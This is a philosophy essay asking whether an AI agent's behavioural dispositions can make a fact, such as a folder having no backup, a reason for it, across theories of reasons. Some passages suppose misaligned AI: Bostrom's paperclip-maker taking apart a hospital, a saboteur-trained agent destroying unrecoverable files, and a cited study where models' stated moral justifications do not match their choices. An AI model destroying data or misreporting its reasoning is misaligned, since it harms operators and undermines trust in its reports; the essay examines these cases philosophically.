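# Can an AI system's behavioural dispositions make a fact a reason for it?

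## What it means for a fact to be a system's reason

In ethics and the philosophy of action, a reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, or one in light of which someone does it. When a software agent stops halfway through a job, its operator wants to know why it stopped and whether it had a good reason. Philosophers disagree about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can literally have reasons, and about what it would need in order to have them. On one view, the system's dispositions, its tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain conditions, are enough. On another, the system must also have goals and represent them internally.

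In an invented case, an operator tells an AI agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to clear disk space. The agent deletes caches and old installers but declines to delete a large folder that has no backup. Whether the missing backup is a reason for the agent to leave the folder alone depends on what "reason" means.

### Three senses of "reason"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. The missing backup counts in favour of leaving the folder alone, because deletion would destroy files that nobody could restore. On the usual view, it does so whether or not the agent ever checked for a backup. Other facts can outweigh or cancel this reason. For example, if the folder holds only temporary files that a program can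 regenerate in a minute, that fact is a defeater. Some AI researchers already use this sense of "reason". *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), a design for ethical AI agents, builds its moral component on normative reasons and allows for new defeaters in new environments.

The normative sense may also apply to things that aren't agents. Watkins (2025), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, argues that there are reasons for a smoke detector to sound when smoke reaches it, although the standard view is that only agents can have reasons to do one thing rather than another. If Watkins is right, the missing backup could be a reason for the disk agent to leave the folder alone even if the agent, like a smoke detector, doesn't act for reasons.

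A motivating reason is the consideration an agent acts on, whether or not it is a good reason, and it may be false. The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened. Nothing favoured the killing, but he still acted on the alleged infidelity. The disk agent would also be acting on something false if it had misread the backup log and a copy of the folder did exist.

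An explanatory reason is anything that explains why something happened, including causes the agent never considered. The folder may have survived because the operating system rejected the delete command, or because the agent's training data contained many transcripts of engineers who left unfamiliar folders alone.

Motivating and explanatory reasons can differ only slightly. In an example Maria Alvarez gives in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, John finds out that Peter has betrayed him and punches him. John's knowledge of the betrayal explains the punch, but he acts on the betrayal itself, which is a fact about Peter and not about John's state of mind. In the disk case, a note in the agent's working memory recording that no backup exists might explain the refusal, but the candidate for a motivating reason is the fact that no backup exists.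 An investigator who finds the note has part of an explanation, but still has to show that the agent acted in light of what the note records.

In an influential 1963 paper, Donald Davidson instead identified an agent's reason with a pair of mental states: a "pro-attitude", roughly a desire, and a belief that the action would serve it. In *Reasons for Action*, Esterhazy (2013) called this family of views arguably the most common theory of reasons, but the encyclopedia now describes it as a minority position. One argument against it is that people mostly deliberate about the world and not about their own beliefs, as when Othello thinks about what Desdemona has done. Another, from Jonathan Dancy, is that it must be possible to act for a good reason, and good reasons are facts, which mental states are not. Treating reasons as facts helps with the disk case, because we can ask whether a fact about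 a folder is the agent's reason without first finding a belief and a desire that make up that reason. Something must still connect the fact to the refusal, and the rival accounts disagree about what.

### Causes of a machine's behaviour

One fact can play several of these roles. *How many kinds of reasons?* (Alvarez 2009) describes a patient, Jess, who has an operation the next day. A nurse cites the operation to justify telling Jess to fast, and Jess cites it to explain to a friend why she is fasting. But a fact can also explain an event without being anyone's reason for acting. A rise in pressure may be the reason why an explosion occurred, but the explosion had no reason of its own for occurring. When someone breaks a Ming vase because they dislike it, their dislike is both the reason why the vase broke and their reason for breaking it. Much of the dispute about AI agents is over whether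 the refusal to delete the folder is more like the explosion or the breaking of the vase.

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, applies the distinction to robots. A robot's programming supplies the structuring causes of its behaviour, and its environment supplies the triggering causes. Both are reasons why the robot behaves as it does, but neither need be a reason for which it behaves that way. Oversleeping can explain why someone missed a lecture without being a consideration they acted on, whereas someone who goes to a doctor because they keep oversleeping does act on that sort of fact. So a complete list of the causes of a robot's behaviour does not settle whether the robot acts in the light of considerations that it takes to favour what it does.

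A full causal explanation of a system's output can leave open which considerations, if any, led to it. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) gives an invented example. A bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network, a program built from many small connected units, has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the whole computation, including the roughly 100,000 integers that encode her data, the ten layers of 128 units, the 150,000 or so weighted connections, and each step of the arithmetic. Lucie still cannot tell whether her low income, her late card payments or her taste in Twitter accounts counted against her. An engineer with a full record of the disk agent's computation could be in the same position.

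### Dispositions and functional roles

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A fragile glass has a disposition to break when something strikes it, even if it never breaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the striking the stimulus condition and the breaking the manifestation. On the simplest analysis, an object has the disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. For the disk agent, C is an order to free space that covers a folder with no backup, and M is leaving that folder in place. Two agents with identical histories can differ in this disposition if one of them would have deleted the folder if the folder's name had been duller.

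The simple analysis has well-known counterexamples, and each has a counterpart in computing.

- **Masks** block the manifestation while the disposition remains, as packing material protects a fragile glass. A script that confirms every deletion before the agent can decline would mask its caution.
- **Mimics** produce the same outcome without the disposition. If the file system rejects the command, the folder survives a careless agent just as it would survive a careful one.
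- **Finks** create or remove the disposition at the moment of testing. Imagine a monitor that swaps in a more cautious model whenever an unprotected folder comes up for deletion.

David Lewis revised the analysis by adding that the object must keep some intrinsic property while it reacts, and that this property must help cause the response. This deals with finks, though arguably not with masks or mimics. It also means that the definition of a disposition refers to the object's internal properties, even without any reference to goals.

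A functional role is a broader notion, covering what typically causes a state, what the state typically causes, and how it interacts with other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simplified example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to end, and wincing or moaning. On this account, any state that plays this role is pain, whether it occurs in neurons or silicon. Early functionalists wrote such roles as a machine table, a list of rules of the form "if the machine is in state *S<sub>i</sub>* and receives input *I<sub>j</sub>*, it goes into state *S<sub>k</sub>* and produces output *O<sub>l</sub>*".

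The reference to other states matters because a single belief or desire rarely determines behaviour by itself. Gene may believe that it will rain and still leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. Similarly, a state that plays the role of taking the missing backup as a reason would tend to arise when a check finds no copy of the folder. Together with something that plays the role of wanting to preserve the operator's data, it would tend to produce a refusal, a warning or an offer to copy the files first. If the operator has explained that the files are worthless, it might produce none of these.

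On a functional account, a state counts as a desire, a goal or taking something as a reason because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Most such accounts leave aside whether the system feels anything. Some philosophers tie desire to feeling, but Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a system could act and respond to moral reasons without being conscious.

### Three readings of one claim

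Someone who maintains that the agent's dispositions make the missing backup a reason for it may mean any of three things.

The boldest reading is constitutive, meaning that the missing backup's being the agent's reason consists in the agent's having the right dispositions. This has a respectable model in the theory of desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which an agent desires an outcome if it has a disposition to do things that would usually produce that outcome, supposing its beliefs were true. Belief has a matching definition in terms of desire, so the two definitions depend on each other. On this reading, if the agent had the right dispositions, an engineer who examined its internals and found nothing resembling a goal would have no grounds for denying that the missing backup was its reason.

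A more cautious speaker means that the dispositions are evidence of an inner state, and that this state makes the missing backup the agent's reason. On this reading, the engineer's discovery would count heavily against the verdict, as a clear scan counts against a diagnosis.

On the remaining reading, which uses "reason" in the normative sense, the dispositions help to make the missing backup count in favour of leaving the folder. Desire-based theories of normative reasons give desires a similar role. In a standard example, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go, because Ronnie wants to dance. If wanting is a matter of having certain dispositions, the agent's dispositions might likewise make the missing backup a reason for the agent to leave the folder. Esterhazy, among others, doubts that a mere tendency could make a fact a normative reason if the agent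 doesn't see the object of that tendency as good.

These readings are easy to confuse, and evidence for one can have no bearing on the others. A thousand trials in which the agent spares unprotected folders and deletes protected ones would be strong evidence of a disposition, but would not show that having a reason consists only of having that disposition, much less that sparing the folders was a good idea.

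### Three accounts of acting for a reason

On the behavioural account, a system's outward dispositions alone determine its reasons. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, uses words like "want" in this purely behaviourist sense, to predict what the agents will do.

On the interpretive account, a system's beliefs, desires and reasons are those included in the best rationalising interpretation of its behaviour. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) starts from Daniel Dennett's version of this account, on which an agent is any system whose behaviour we explain well by treating it as an agent.

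On the architectural account, a system must also have the right internal representations or processes to have goals, and so to act for reasons. In Jerry Fodor's version, these are inner states that have content, cause behaviour, and largely fit the generalisations of everyday psychology.

The choice between accounts makes little difference for some systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider agents whose designers store observations and goals as English sentences in a memory file, which a language model uses for planning. They conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires on nearly every theory they survey. The accounts give different answers when a tendency to spare unprotected folders comes from training alone and no stored sentence mentions backups. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports the same division among theories of belief, some based on inner representations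 and others on behaviour, and notes that none is universally accepted.

### Why the answer matters

One method for teaching machines what people value is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. A reward function is a numerical score that represents what the person cares about. Suppose the operator has kept an old folder for six years. The operator may treasure it or may have forgotten it exists. If people's dispositions constitute their values, enough evidence of what they do, and of what they would do in other conditions, should in principle reveal those values. If behaviour is only evidence of values, the machine also needs some way to tell whether the operator cares about the folder or has forgotten it.

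People face the same problem when they judge a machine by its conduct, and with language models they may also be tempted to trust the model's own explanation. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models on moral dilemmas. Nearly all the justifications used the language of the highest stages on a scale of human moral development, regardless of the model's size or design, and in some of the models the stated justification did not match the choice. The paper infers from correlations that alignment training produces this pattern by teaching models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning. Since a model's stated justification may not match its choice, a disk agent's remark about backups cannot by itself establish that the agent acted because a backup was missing.

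*Against Coercion* (2026) connects the two problems by arguing that a model cannot handle demanding interactions with people unless it can track their reasons, and that a system that can respond to someone else's reasons might well respond to its own. The last step is more a challenge than a proof, because a system could predict the operator's reasons very accurately without acting on any of them.

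### The order of decisions

Anyone judging the disk case should first settle which sense of "reason" is meant. If the operator wants to know whether leaving the folder was right, the answer depends on what the folder holds, who needs it and whether anyone could rebuild it. If the operator only wants to know why the folder is still there, a permission error in the command log may be a sufficient answer. The accounts disagree about whether the agent acted in light of the missing backup.

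Next, the judge chooses an account, which determines what a test can show. Suppose the judge creates a backup, keeps the folder's name, size and age the same, and finds that the agent now deletes the folder. On the behavioural account, a consistent pattern of such results could settle the matter. On the architectural account, the results would help, but the judge would still have to look inside the system for a state that represents the backup and helps to produce the refusal. On the interpretive account, the judge would ask whether reading the agent as protecting the data makes better sense of everything else it did that afternoon, including what it deleted.

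Inferences about values should come last. Even if the agent refused because there was no backup, it may have been trying to preserve the operator's files, avoid a complaint, or follow a rule about backups that it would apply just as strictly to a folder of junk. A single refusal is consistent with all three aims, which would lead to different behaviour on the next machine.

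## Deciding whether a fact counts in favour of what a system does

The fact that the folder has no backup can count in favour of keeping it even if the disk agent never checked for one. What the agent needs to act on that fact is a separate question. The puzzle about normative reasons is what makes a fact favour an option, and why it may do so for one agent but not another. Many philosophers try to explain both by what the agent wants.

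### Reasons that depend on desires

Bernard Williams set the terms of the modern debate around 1980. He tied an agent's reasons to the agent's "subjective motivational set" of desires, evaluations, attitudes and projects, a position philosophers call internalism. According to *The Reasoning View*, a chapter by Artūrs Logins, the closest Williams's papers come to a definition is that an agent has a reason to do something only if "a sound deliberative route" leads from that set to doing it. For Williams, deliberation includes working out means to ends, imagining what an outcome would be like, and correcting mistakes. In his best-known example, a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in a bottle for gin. He has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, because sound deliberation would start from what the bottle actually contains.

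If internalism is right, the disk agent's reasons depend on what it cares about, assuming it cares about anything. If it aims to do what the operator would want, it can reason in a few steps from the missing backup to leaving the folder alone or asking first. If it cares only about freeing disk space, it can't reach that conclusion by sound deliberation. The operator could then call the agent reckless or badly built, but couldn't accuse it of ignoring a reason it had. Many cases will be vague because Williams never specified which kinds of deliberation are sound. He accepted this because he thought it is often vague what people have reason to do.

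The usual argument for tying reasons to desires has two premises: a reason must be able to move the agent who has it, and only a desire moves an agent. Schroeder, in *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, thinks that critics have made fairly conclusive points against this argument, and offers another, about where to look for an explanation of reasons. Some reasons are reasons for everybody. If Katie needs help, everyone has a reason to help her. Other reasons belong only to some people, and Schroeder argues that we should study these, because we can compare the people who have them with the people who don't. To find out what makes one person the ancestor of another, it would be a mistake to start with Eve. Everyone descends from her, so her case could not rule out any feature that all human beings share.

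The contrasting cases are Ronnie, who likes dancing, and Bradley, who can't stand it. The fact that there will be dancing at tonight's party is a reason for Ronnie to go and a reason for Bradley to stay away. Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, defends a theory of such cases that comes down to a formula:

> R is a reason for X to do A when X desires some outcome p, and R helps explain why X's doing A promotes p.

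Ronnie wants to dance (p), and there will be dancing at the party (R). R helps explain why going to the party (A) would promote his dancing, so R is a reason for him to go. Bradley wants to avoid dancing, and the same fact helps explain why staying at home would promote that.

Schroeder treats Ronnie's liking to dance as a background condition, not as part of his reason, which is just that there will be dancing. Some philosophers hold instead that the reason includes both facts. Similarly, a person must meet certain conditions to be president of the United States, but those conditions aren't part of the president. The same fact can therefore be a reason because of two different desires. If Susan wants coffee and also wants to talk philosophy, and philosophers gather where there is coffee, then the coffee in the lounge is a reason for her to go there given either desire.

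Schroeder also understands "promotes" very loosely. Suppose a driver who wants to be home by six can choose between two equally pretty routes, one with a one per cent chance of arriving on time and the other with none. That slim chance is still some reason to take the first route.

In the disk case, let p be the survival of the operator's files, let A be leaving the folder in place, and let R be the fact that the files have no backup. If the agent desires p, then R is a reason for it to do A. Leaving the folder in place helps the files survive, and the missing backup helps explain why, since with a backup they would survive even if the folder were deleted. If the agent also wants free space, the folder's size is a reason to delete it. The formula allows reasons on both sides and does not determine which side is stronger.

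### From dispositions to reasons

Schroeder leaves open what a desire is, so long as it is a psychological state that we can explain without normative terms. We can use Michael Smith's account of desire here. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith distinguished beliefs from desires by their dispositions. When an agent perceives that the files aren't safe, a belief that they are safe tends to disappear, while a desire that they be safe tends to persist and disposes the agent to make them safe. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith treats an intrinsic desire, meaning a desire for something for its own sake, as consisting of dispositions to feel as well as to act. Someone who wants p in this way tends to be pleased when imagining p and to do what they believe will bring p about.

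Smith suggests that innate drives, once they connect with perception and movement, are desires and beliefs in their most primitive form, and that kangaroos, magpies, great white sharks and perhaps some insects therefore have them. If we set feeling aside for now, we can argue in five steps from his view and Schroeder's formula that a machine has reasons.

1. When a deletion would destroy the only copy of something, the disk agent tends to look for space elsewhere, offer to copy the files, or ask the operator. It does this with many kinds of file, and tries another method when one fails.
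2. A system whose dispositions converge on an outcome in this way desires that outcome. So the agent desires that the operator's files survive.
3. Leaving the folder in place promotes their survival.
4. The missing backup helps to explain why it does.
5. By Schroeder's formula, the missing backup is a reason for the agent to leave the folder in place.

No step refers to a stored goal. Someone who rejects the conclusion because the agent has no goals inside it must reject step 2, and someone who thinks that wanting a thing never creates a reason to pursue it must reject the formula. The dispositions here supply only the desire, while the facts about the disk determine what would satisfy it.

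Neither Schroeder nor Smith draws this conclusion about machines, and Smith's view would rule it out for many of them. He holds that sharks and kangaroos have motivating reasons but no normative ones. In his view, a creature has a normative reason only if it can believe that it would be open to reasoned criticism for ignoring that reason without an excuse or justification. An agent built on a language model can produce sentences about deserved criticism, but whether it believes them depends on what belief requires, which is as contested as what desire requires.

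### The man who turns on radios

In his 1993 essay *Putting Rationality in Its Place*, Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He isn't hoping for music or news, and he sees nothing good in the radio's being on. Quinn concluded that the disposition gives the man no reason to turn on radios, not even a weak one.

The five-step argument seems to give the opposite result. If the disposition amounts to a desire that radios be on, then the fact that this knob switches on this radio is a reason for him to turn it. Training might have left the disk agent in a similar condition, with a tendency to spare folders that have no backup but nothing it would treat as the point of sparing them.

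A defender might answer that the man's disposition is too narrow to be a desire. If he does nothing when the radio is unplugged or the knob is stuck, he has something more like a reflex, and step 2 doesn't apply to him. But suppose he also carries spare batteries and leaves work early to reach an electrical shop before it closes. His behaviour now looks much more like the pursuit of a goal, which makes it more plausible that he has a desire. It is still just as pointless, though, so the added complexity doesn't make it more plausible that he has a reason.

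Smith's reference to feeling allows a different reply. If the man takes no pleasure in the thought of radios playing, he has at most half of an intrinsic desire. But the disk agent may also have only that half. A functionalist could define pleasure by its role and look for a state in the agent that plays that role, but a refusal to delete a folder would be little evidence of such a state.

T. M. Scanlon took Quinn's example to show that desire, in the ordinary sense, involves a tendency to see something good about its object. If so, to desire that the files survive, the disk agent would have to see something worthwhile in their survival. Desires would then be a poor foundation for reasons, since having a desire would already involve taking something to be a reason.

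Quinn's case seriously weakens the idea that any stable tendency gives a system reasons. It is less decisive against a view that requires more than a stable tendency, partly because our intuition is about a man. We picture someone with a job and friends, whose habit interferes with everything else he cares about and who would be glad to lose it. A machine might have no other concerns for its dispositions to interfere with, so it is hard to know how far our reaction to the man should apply to it.

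### Reasons to do terrible things

Nick Bostrom's imaginary paperclip-maker is an AI system that makes paperclips whatever the consequences. By Schroeder's formula, the steel in a hospital is a reason for it to take the hospital apart. The same problem arises if a saboteur trains a second agent until it is reliably disposed to destroy whatever nobody can restore. By the formula, the missing backup is again a reason for this agent to delete the folder, just as the dancing is a reason for Bradley to stay away from the party.

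Schroeder discusses human versions of the problem. Cousin Lucille wants, above all else, to be a successful axe-murderer. Aunt Margaret wants to recreate a scene from a Martha Stewart catalogue on Mars, which would require building her own spacecraft. Schroeder accepts that Lucille has a reason to stake out victims and that Margaret has one to start building, although it seems that they have none at all. He denies that these reasons carry much weight.

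Much of the objection's force comes from what Schroeder calls Proportionalism, the assumption that a reason has more weight when the desire behind it is stronger and when the action promotes that desire better. Given this assumption, Lucille ought, all things considered, to sharpen her axe. Without it, the formula doesn't imply anything about what she ought to do, because it determines which facts are reasons but not how much weight they have.

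Schroeder still has to explain why it sounds false that Lucille has any reason to stake out victims. He suggests that people mention reasons when they think them worth considering, so a listener who hears "there is a reason" expects a good one, especially if the speaker doesn't say what it is. For example, the claim that you have a reason to eat your car sounds absurd. It sounds slightly less absurd once he adds that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, and even less absurd once he admits that this is about as poor as a reason can get.

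Schroeder's rough account of weight is that a weighty reason is one on which an agent *ought* to place weight, and further reasons determine how much. Suppose you see Tom Grabit leave the library with a book under his shirt. You have a good reason to believe that he stole it. Then you learn that Tom has an identical twin. This doesn't show that Tom is innocent, but it is a reason to place less weight on what you saw.

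This reply works better for people than for the paperclip-maker. Schroeder explains a reason's weight by what the agent ought to do, what it ought to do by its reasons, and its reasons by its desires. If a machine wants only paperclips, it is unclear what could give it a reason to put little weight on the steel in the hospital. Schroeder proposes that moral reasons may be ones that any desire would support, and his loose notion of promotion makes this easier to believe. He concedes that the proposal needs much more defence. For the paperclip-maker, that defence would have to show that sparing the hospital promotes making paperclips. So a desire-based theorist can consistently deny that the saboteur's agent ought to delete the folder, but has not yet shown that the agent has a strong reason not to.

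### Reasons that don't depend on desires

Realists about reasons, such as Scanlon and Derek Parfit, avoid the problem by denying that reasons come from desires. In their view, being a reason is basic, and we can explain it only by saying that a reason counts in favour of something. Their best argument comes from cases such as Parfit's imagined man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. The man surely has a reason to avoid the agony, although he doesn't care about it. Realists add that people can ask whether the things they want are worth wanting, and usually answer by thinking about those things rather than their own desires.

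Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, proposes that machines should try to find out what people want instead of pursuing fixed objectives. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) reply that people sometimes want things that aren't good. They argue that a machine should respond to normative reasons when it adopts ends as well as when it chooses means, and that a machine which cleverly pursues pointless ends isn't really intelligent. This demand is hard to make sense of on a strictly desire-based view, because a machine could then criticise an end only by appealing to something else it already wanted.

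For a realist, the missing backup favours sparing the folder because of what the operator stands to lose, whatever the dispositions of the disk agent or the saboteur's agent. But realists still have to say which things can have reasons. A power surge that is about to wipe the disk has no reason to stop. Scanlon treats a reason as a relation between a fact, an agent, a set of circumstances and an action, so there must be an agent for there to be a reason. Dispositions could matter here, as part of what makes a system an agent.

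Realism's drawback is that it leaves the favouring itself unexplained. One rival theory, the reasoning view, offers an explanation. Schmidt counts this as an attraction of the theory in *Where reasons and reasoning come apart*, although she argues that the theory is false.

### Reasons as premises of good reasoning

According to the reasoning view, a fact is a normative reason for doing something if it can serve as a premise in good reasoning towards doing it. Schmidt works with Jonathan Way's version, in which the reasoning starts from a belief in the fact, perhaps together with other correct attitudes the agent has. There must be a good pattern of reasoning to follow, but the agent need not follow it or even know the fact. In *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?*, Paakkunainen (2017) puts the idea in terms of what good deliberation would take into account if the deliberator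 knew the relevant non-normative facts.

In the disk case, the pattern might start from the missing backup and an aim of keeping the operator's data safe, and end with leaving the folder in place. Kieran Setiya's version explicitly includes dispositions. He holds that a fact is a reason for someone to act if they have psychological states, free of false beliefs, that together with a belief in that fact would move them to act through a *good* disposition of practical thought. A system's dispositions alone would therefore not be enough, because some of them might be bad.

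The view can exclude villains' reasons altogether, whereas Schroeder can only give them little weight. *The Reasoning View* considers a villain who wants to end human life and knows that only a nuclear war would do it. Reasoning from this desire and belief to starting the war looks valid. Conor McHugh and Way block this step by requiring the starting attitudes to be fitting, which the villain's desire is not. Samuel Asarnow appeals to defeaters instead. Caligula may reason well from his desire for pleasure to harming innocent people, but the fact that morality forbids the harm defeats the inference. On either account, the missing backup would not be a reason for the saboteur's agent to delete the folder. Both accounts also start from a normative notion. McHugh and Way treat fittingness as basic, much as realists treat reasons as basic.

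Schmidt argues that some premises of good reasoning aren't reasons for its conclusion. In her main example, Peter wakes up with a hangover, having forgotten that it is his wedding anniversary. He finds that he intends to go to the florist's, and infers that today must be the anniversary. Since he gives his husband Bob ten red roses every year, he decides to give him roses today. Peter has reasoned well, but his intention to go to the florist's is no reason to give Bob roses, because he intended to go only to get them. He also couldn't sensibly weigh that intention against, say, the bad conditions in which the roses are grown.

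The disk agent could reason like Peter. It might find in its notes an unexplained plan to skip the folder, infer that it must have found no backup earlier, and leave the folder in place. The plan is good evidence that no backup exists, but it doesn't count in favour of leaving the folder.

Kietzmann (2023), in *Why reasons and reasoning don't come apart*, answers by distinguishing a train of reasoning, the thinking someone actually does, from the abstract patterns it follows. Peter's single train of reasoning follows two patterns, one aimed at a true belief about what day it is and the other at acting well. The intention to visit the florist belongs to the first pattern, so it is a reason only to believe that today is the anniversary.

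Schmidt anticipated this kind of reply and worried that it might divide reasoning too finely. Bob's promise to bake a cake is a reason for him to buy flour, although several steps lie between the promise and the purchase. Kietzmann can allow for this, because all the steps are practical. Schmidt also argues that practical and theoretical reasoning can be impossible to separate, as when a bomber pilot works out how to hit a munitions factory and realises that the bombs will also destroy a school. Kietzmann holds that working out side effects still aims at truth, even when the pilot does it to decide what to do. He compares this to chess, where the point of the moves is still checkmate even if a player is trying to lose to the boss.

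In Schmidt's other example, Haya reads one reliable forecast of snow at Christmas and another of no snow, and rightly suspends judgement. The forecast of snow is a premise in her reasoning, but it is a reason to expect snow, not to suspend judgement. Kietzmann responds with a revised view, on which the reason is strictly the whole set of premises, and people name one of them when the context makes the rest clear.

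Kietzmann's treatment of Peter is convincing, and it gives the right result for the disk agent's notes. His treatment of Haya has a drawback. If reasons are whole sets of premises, "the missing backup" is only shorthand for a set that also includes the value of the files and the lack of any other way to restore them. Schroeder introduced background conditions so that ordinary statements about single reasons could be literally true.

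### Reasons from the standards of a kind

Smith now derives reasons from what an agent is. His earlier theory depended on ideal reasoners coming to share the same basic desires, and he no longer thinks his argument that they would was sound. Smith (2018), in *From Knowledge of Our Existence to Normative Knowledge*, starts with the heart, an organ whose function is to pump enough blood around the body. This description is enough for a doctor to rank hearts from best to worst and to say that a weak one isn't doing what it is supposed to do. Smith thinks agents can be ranked in the same way. An agent is something that can know the world it lives in and realise its desires there, so an ideal agent does both as fully and reliably as possible. An ordinary agent's reasons then depend on what its ideal counterpart would want it to do.

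Smith admitted in 2018 that these standards were modest and left it open whether everyone has reason to act morally. Smith has since tried to show that everyone does. Smith argues that an ideal agent must be able to keep doing what it has most reason to do, and that its own later desires and other agents could both prevent this. Smith concludes that ideal agents want everyone to have the abilities that agency requires, and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. Since every agent's ideal counterpart has these desires, every agent that can have normative reasons has reasons to help and not to interfere, whatever it wants. Destroying the only copy of the operator's files would clearly be interference, so if the saboteur's agent can have normative reasons, it has as much reason as the disk agent to spare the folder.

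Michael Bukowski has objected to several steps in this argument. He points out that good members of a functional kind needn't preserve their own abilities, since a good missile destroys itself. Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, defends Smith. A missile must keep working until it has done its job, and she argues that an agent's job is never done. People don't care for their friends or look after their health in order to be finished with it. Bukowski also doubts that an agent's relation to other people is enough like its relation to its own future self. Lindeman replies that an agent can affect both, and that its future self will depend on what other people do as well as on what it does now. Because it can't know in advance whom it will need, it has grounds not to interfere with anyone. She is still not convinced that Smith's project succeeds.

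Her reply also fits people better than software. An operator may start an agent to clean one disk and shut the agent down an hour later. If the agent's desires concern only that job, it is more like the missile than a person with friends and a future, and the argument that it must care about everyone's abilities is much weaker.

Watkins extends reasons well beyond agents. He argues that there are reasons for a Venus flytrap, as well as for a smoke detector, to respond as it does when something stimulates it, in the flytrap's case by closing around its prey. He thinks such cases are especially bad for theories that analyse reasons through good practical reasoning, which makes sense, since neither a flytrap nor a smoke detector can reason.

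Kietzmann has the opposite intuition about similar cases. Sunshine may favour a sunflower's turning its head, and a nearby gazelle may favour a lion's giving chase, but he finds it strained to call these genuine normative reasons, because sunflowers and lions can't treat anything as a reason. He thinks such facts only let an observer judge whether the behaviour is appropriate. The two sides may disagree more about how much the word "reason" implies than about flytraps. Smoke detectors have reasons to sound if the word implies only that something is the right response by some standard, but not if it implies a demand that the thing could recognise and try to meet.

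### Sharing a form of life

In his 2026 dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff argues that none of the main accounts of reasons gives a convincing answer to whether AI systems can have moral reasons. His own account draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words and rules have meaning only within a "form of life", a shared background of activities and reactions. Graff argues that AI systems don't share our form of life, so neither existing systems nor those of the foreseeable future have moral reasons. Utrecht University's announcement of the thesis, *PhD defence Joris Graff*, describes this background as a moral community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible.

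Graff (2024) makes a related argument in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*. When people learn from moral examples, their form of life helps them see how to extend those examples to new cases. A machine without that background may generalise in ways that nobody wanted. The disk agent might learn from many examples that careful engineers keep folders with no backup, and then refuse to delete a folder of stolen passwords because it has no backup.

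This second argument concerns reliability, which tests could help assess. The claim about moral reasons is harder to assess because it depends on how much of a form of life a system must share. Language models learn from an enormous record of people praising, blaming and correcting each other, and operators correct them in the same terms. But nobody holds a disk agent responsible as they would a careless colleague, and the agent has no standing to hold anyone else responsible. The university's summary says only that AI systems are not *fully* part of the moral community, and if membership comes in degrees, having moral reasons may too.

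### Verdicts on the two agents

The table applies each view to the disk agent and to the agent that the saboteur trained to destroy whatever nobody can restore.

| View | Is the missing backup a reason for the disk agent to spare the folder? | Is it a reason for the saboteur's agent to delete the folder? |
|---|---|---|
| Williams's internalism | Yes, if sound deliberation leads there from what the agent already cares about | Yes, if sound deliberation from its motivations leads to deletion |
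| Schroeder's formula with dispositional desires | Yes, if its dispositions amount to a desire that the files survive | Yes, though the reason may have almost no weight |
| Realism (Scanlon, Parfit) | Yes, if the agent can have reasons at all; its desires are irrelevant | No; if it can have reasons, the missing backup is a reason to spare the folder |
| The reasoning view | Yes, if good reasoning leads there from the missing backup and the agent's fitting attitudes | No, because its aim is not fitting or because a moral prohibition is a defeater |
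| Smith's standards for agents | Yes, if it can understand that it is open to reasoned criticism | No; if it meets the same condition, it has a reason not to interfere with the operator |
| Watkins on non-agents | Possibly, even if it is not an agent | Unclear, because the answer depends on whether the saboteur's purpose sets the standard |
| Graff's form of life | Not a moral reason | Not a moral reason, and it has no moral reason to spare the folder either |

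## Deciding whether a system acts on a fact: the dispositions required

A fact can favour an action without being anyone's reason for performing it. In an example from Susanne Mantel's *Determined by Reasons*, Finn ought to turn off a horror film because a child is coming into the room. He does turn it off, but only to annoy Lisa. Field (2019), in a review of the book, says Finn acts in accordance with a normative reason but not for it, and that he doesn't seem to deserve praise once we know his motive. The disk agent may be like Finn. If it leaves the large folder alone only because big deletions are slow and would keep it from finishing early, the missing backup favours what it does but isn't its motivating reason.

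### A desire and a belief that cause the act

Davidson identified an agent's reason with a desire and a belief, and held that the pair must also cause the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* shows why with the case of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes that Gus can give him one, but he may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip, so if Larry went for the haircut, something must make the first pair the explanation rather than the second. Davidson thought that only causation could do this. Likewise, the disk agent might want both to protect the operator's files and to finish early, and leaving the folder alone serves both aims.

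Davidson himself found the difficulty with this answer. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief give him a reason to loosen his grip, and they cause it to loosen, but he doesn't drop the man intentionally.

Software can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the disk agent aims to protect the operator's files, finds no backup of the folder, and keeps repeating the check to be sure until the session runs out of time. The folder survives because of the agent's aim and its finding, but the agent never chose to leave it alone.

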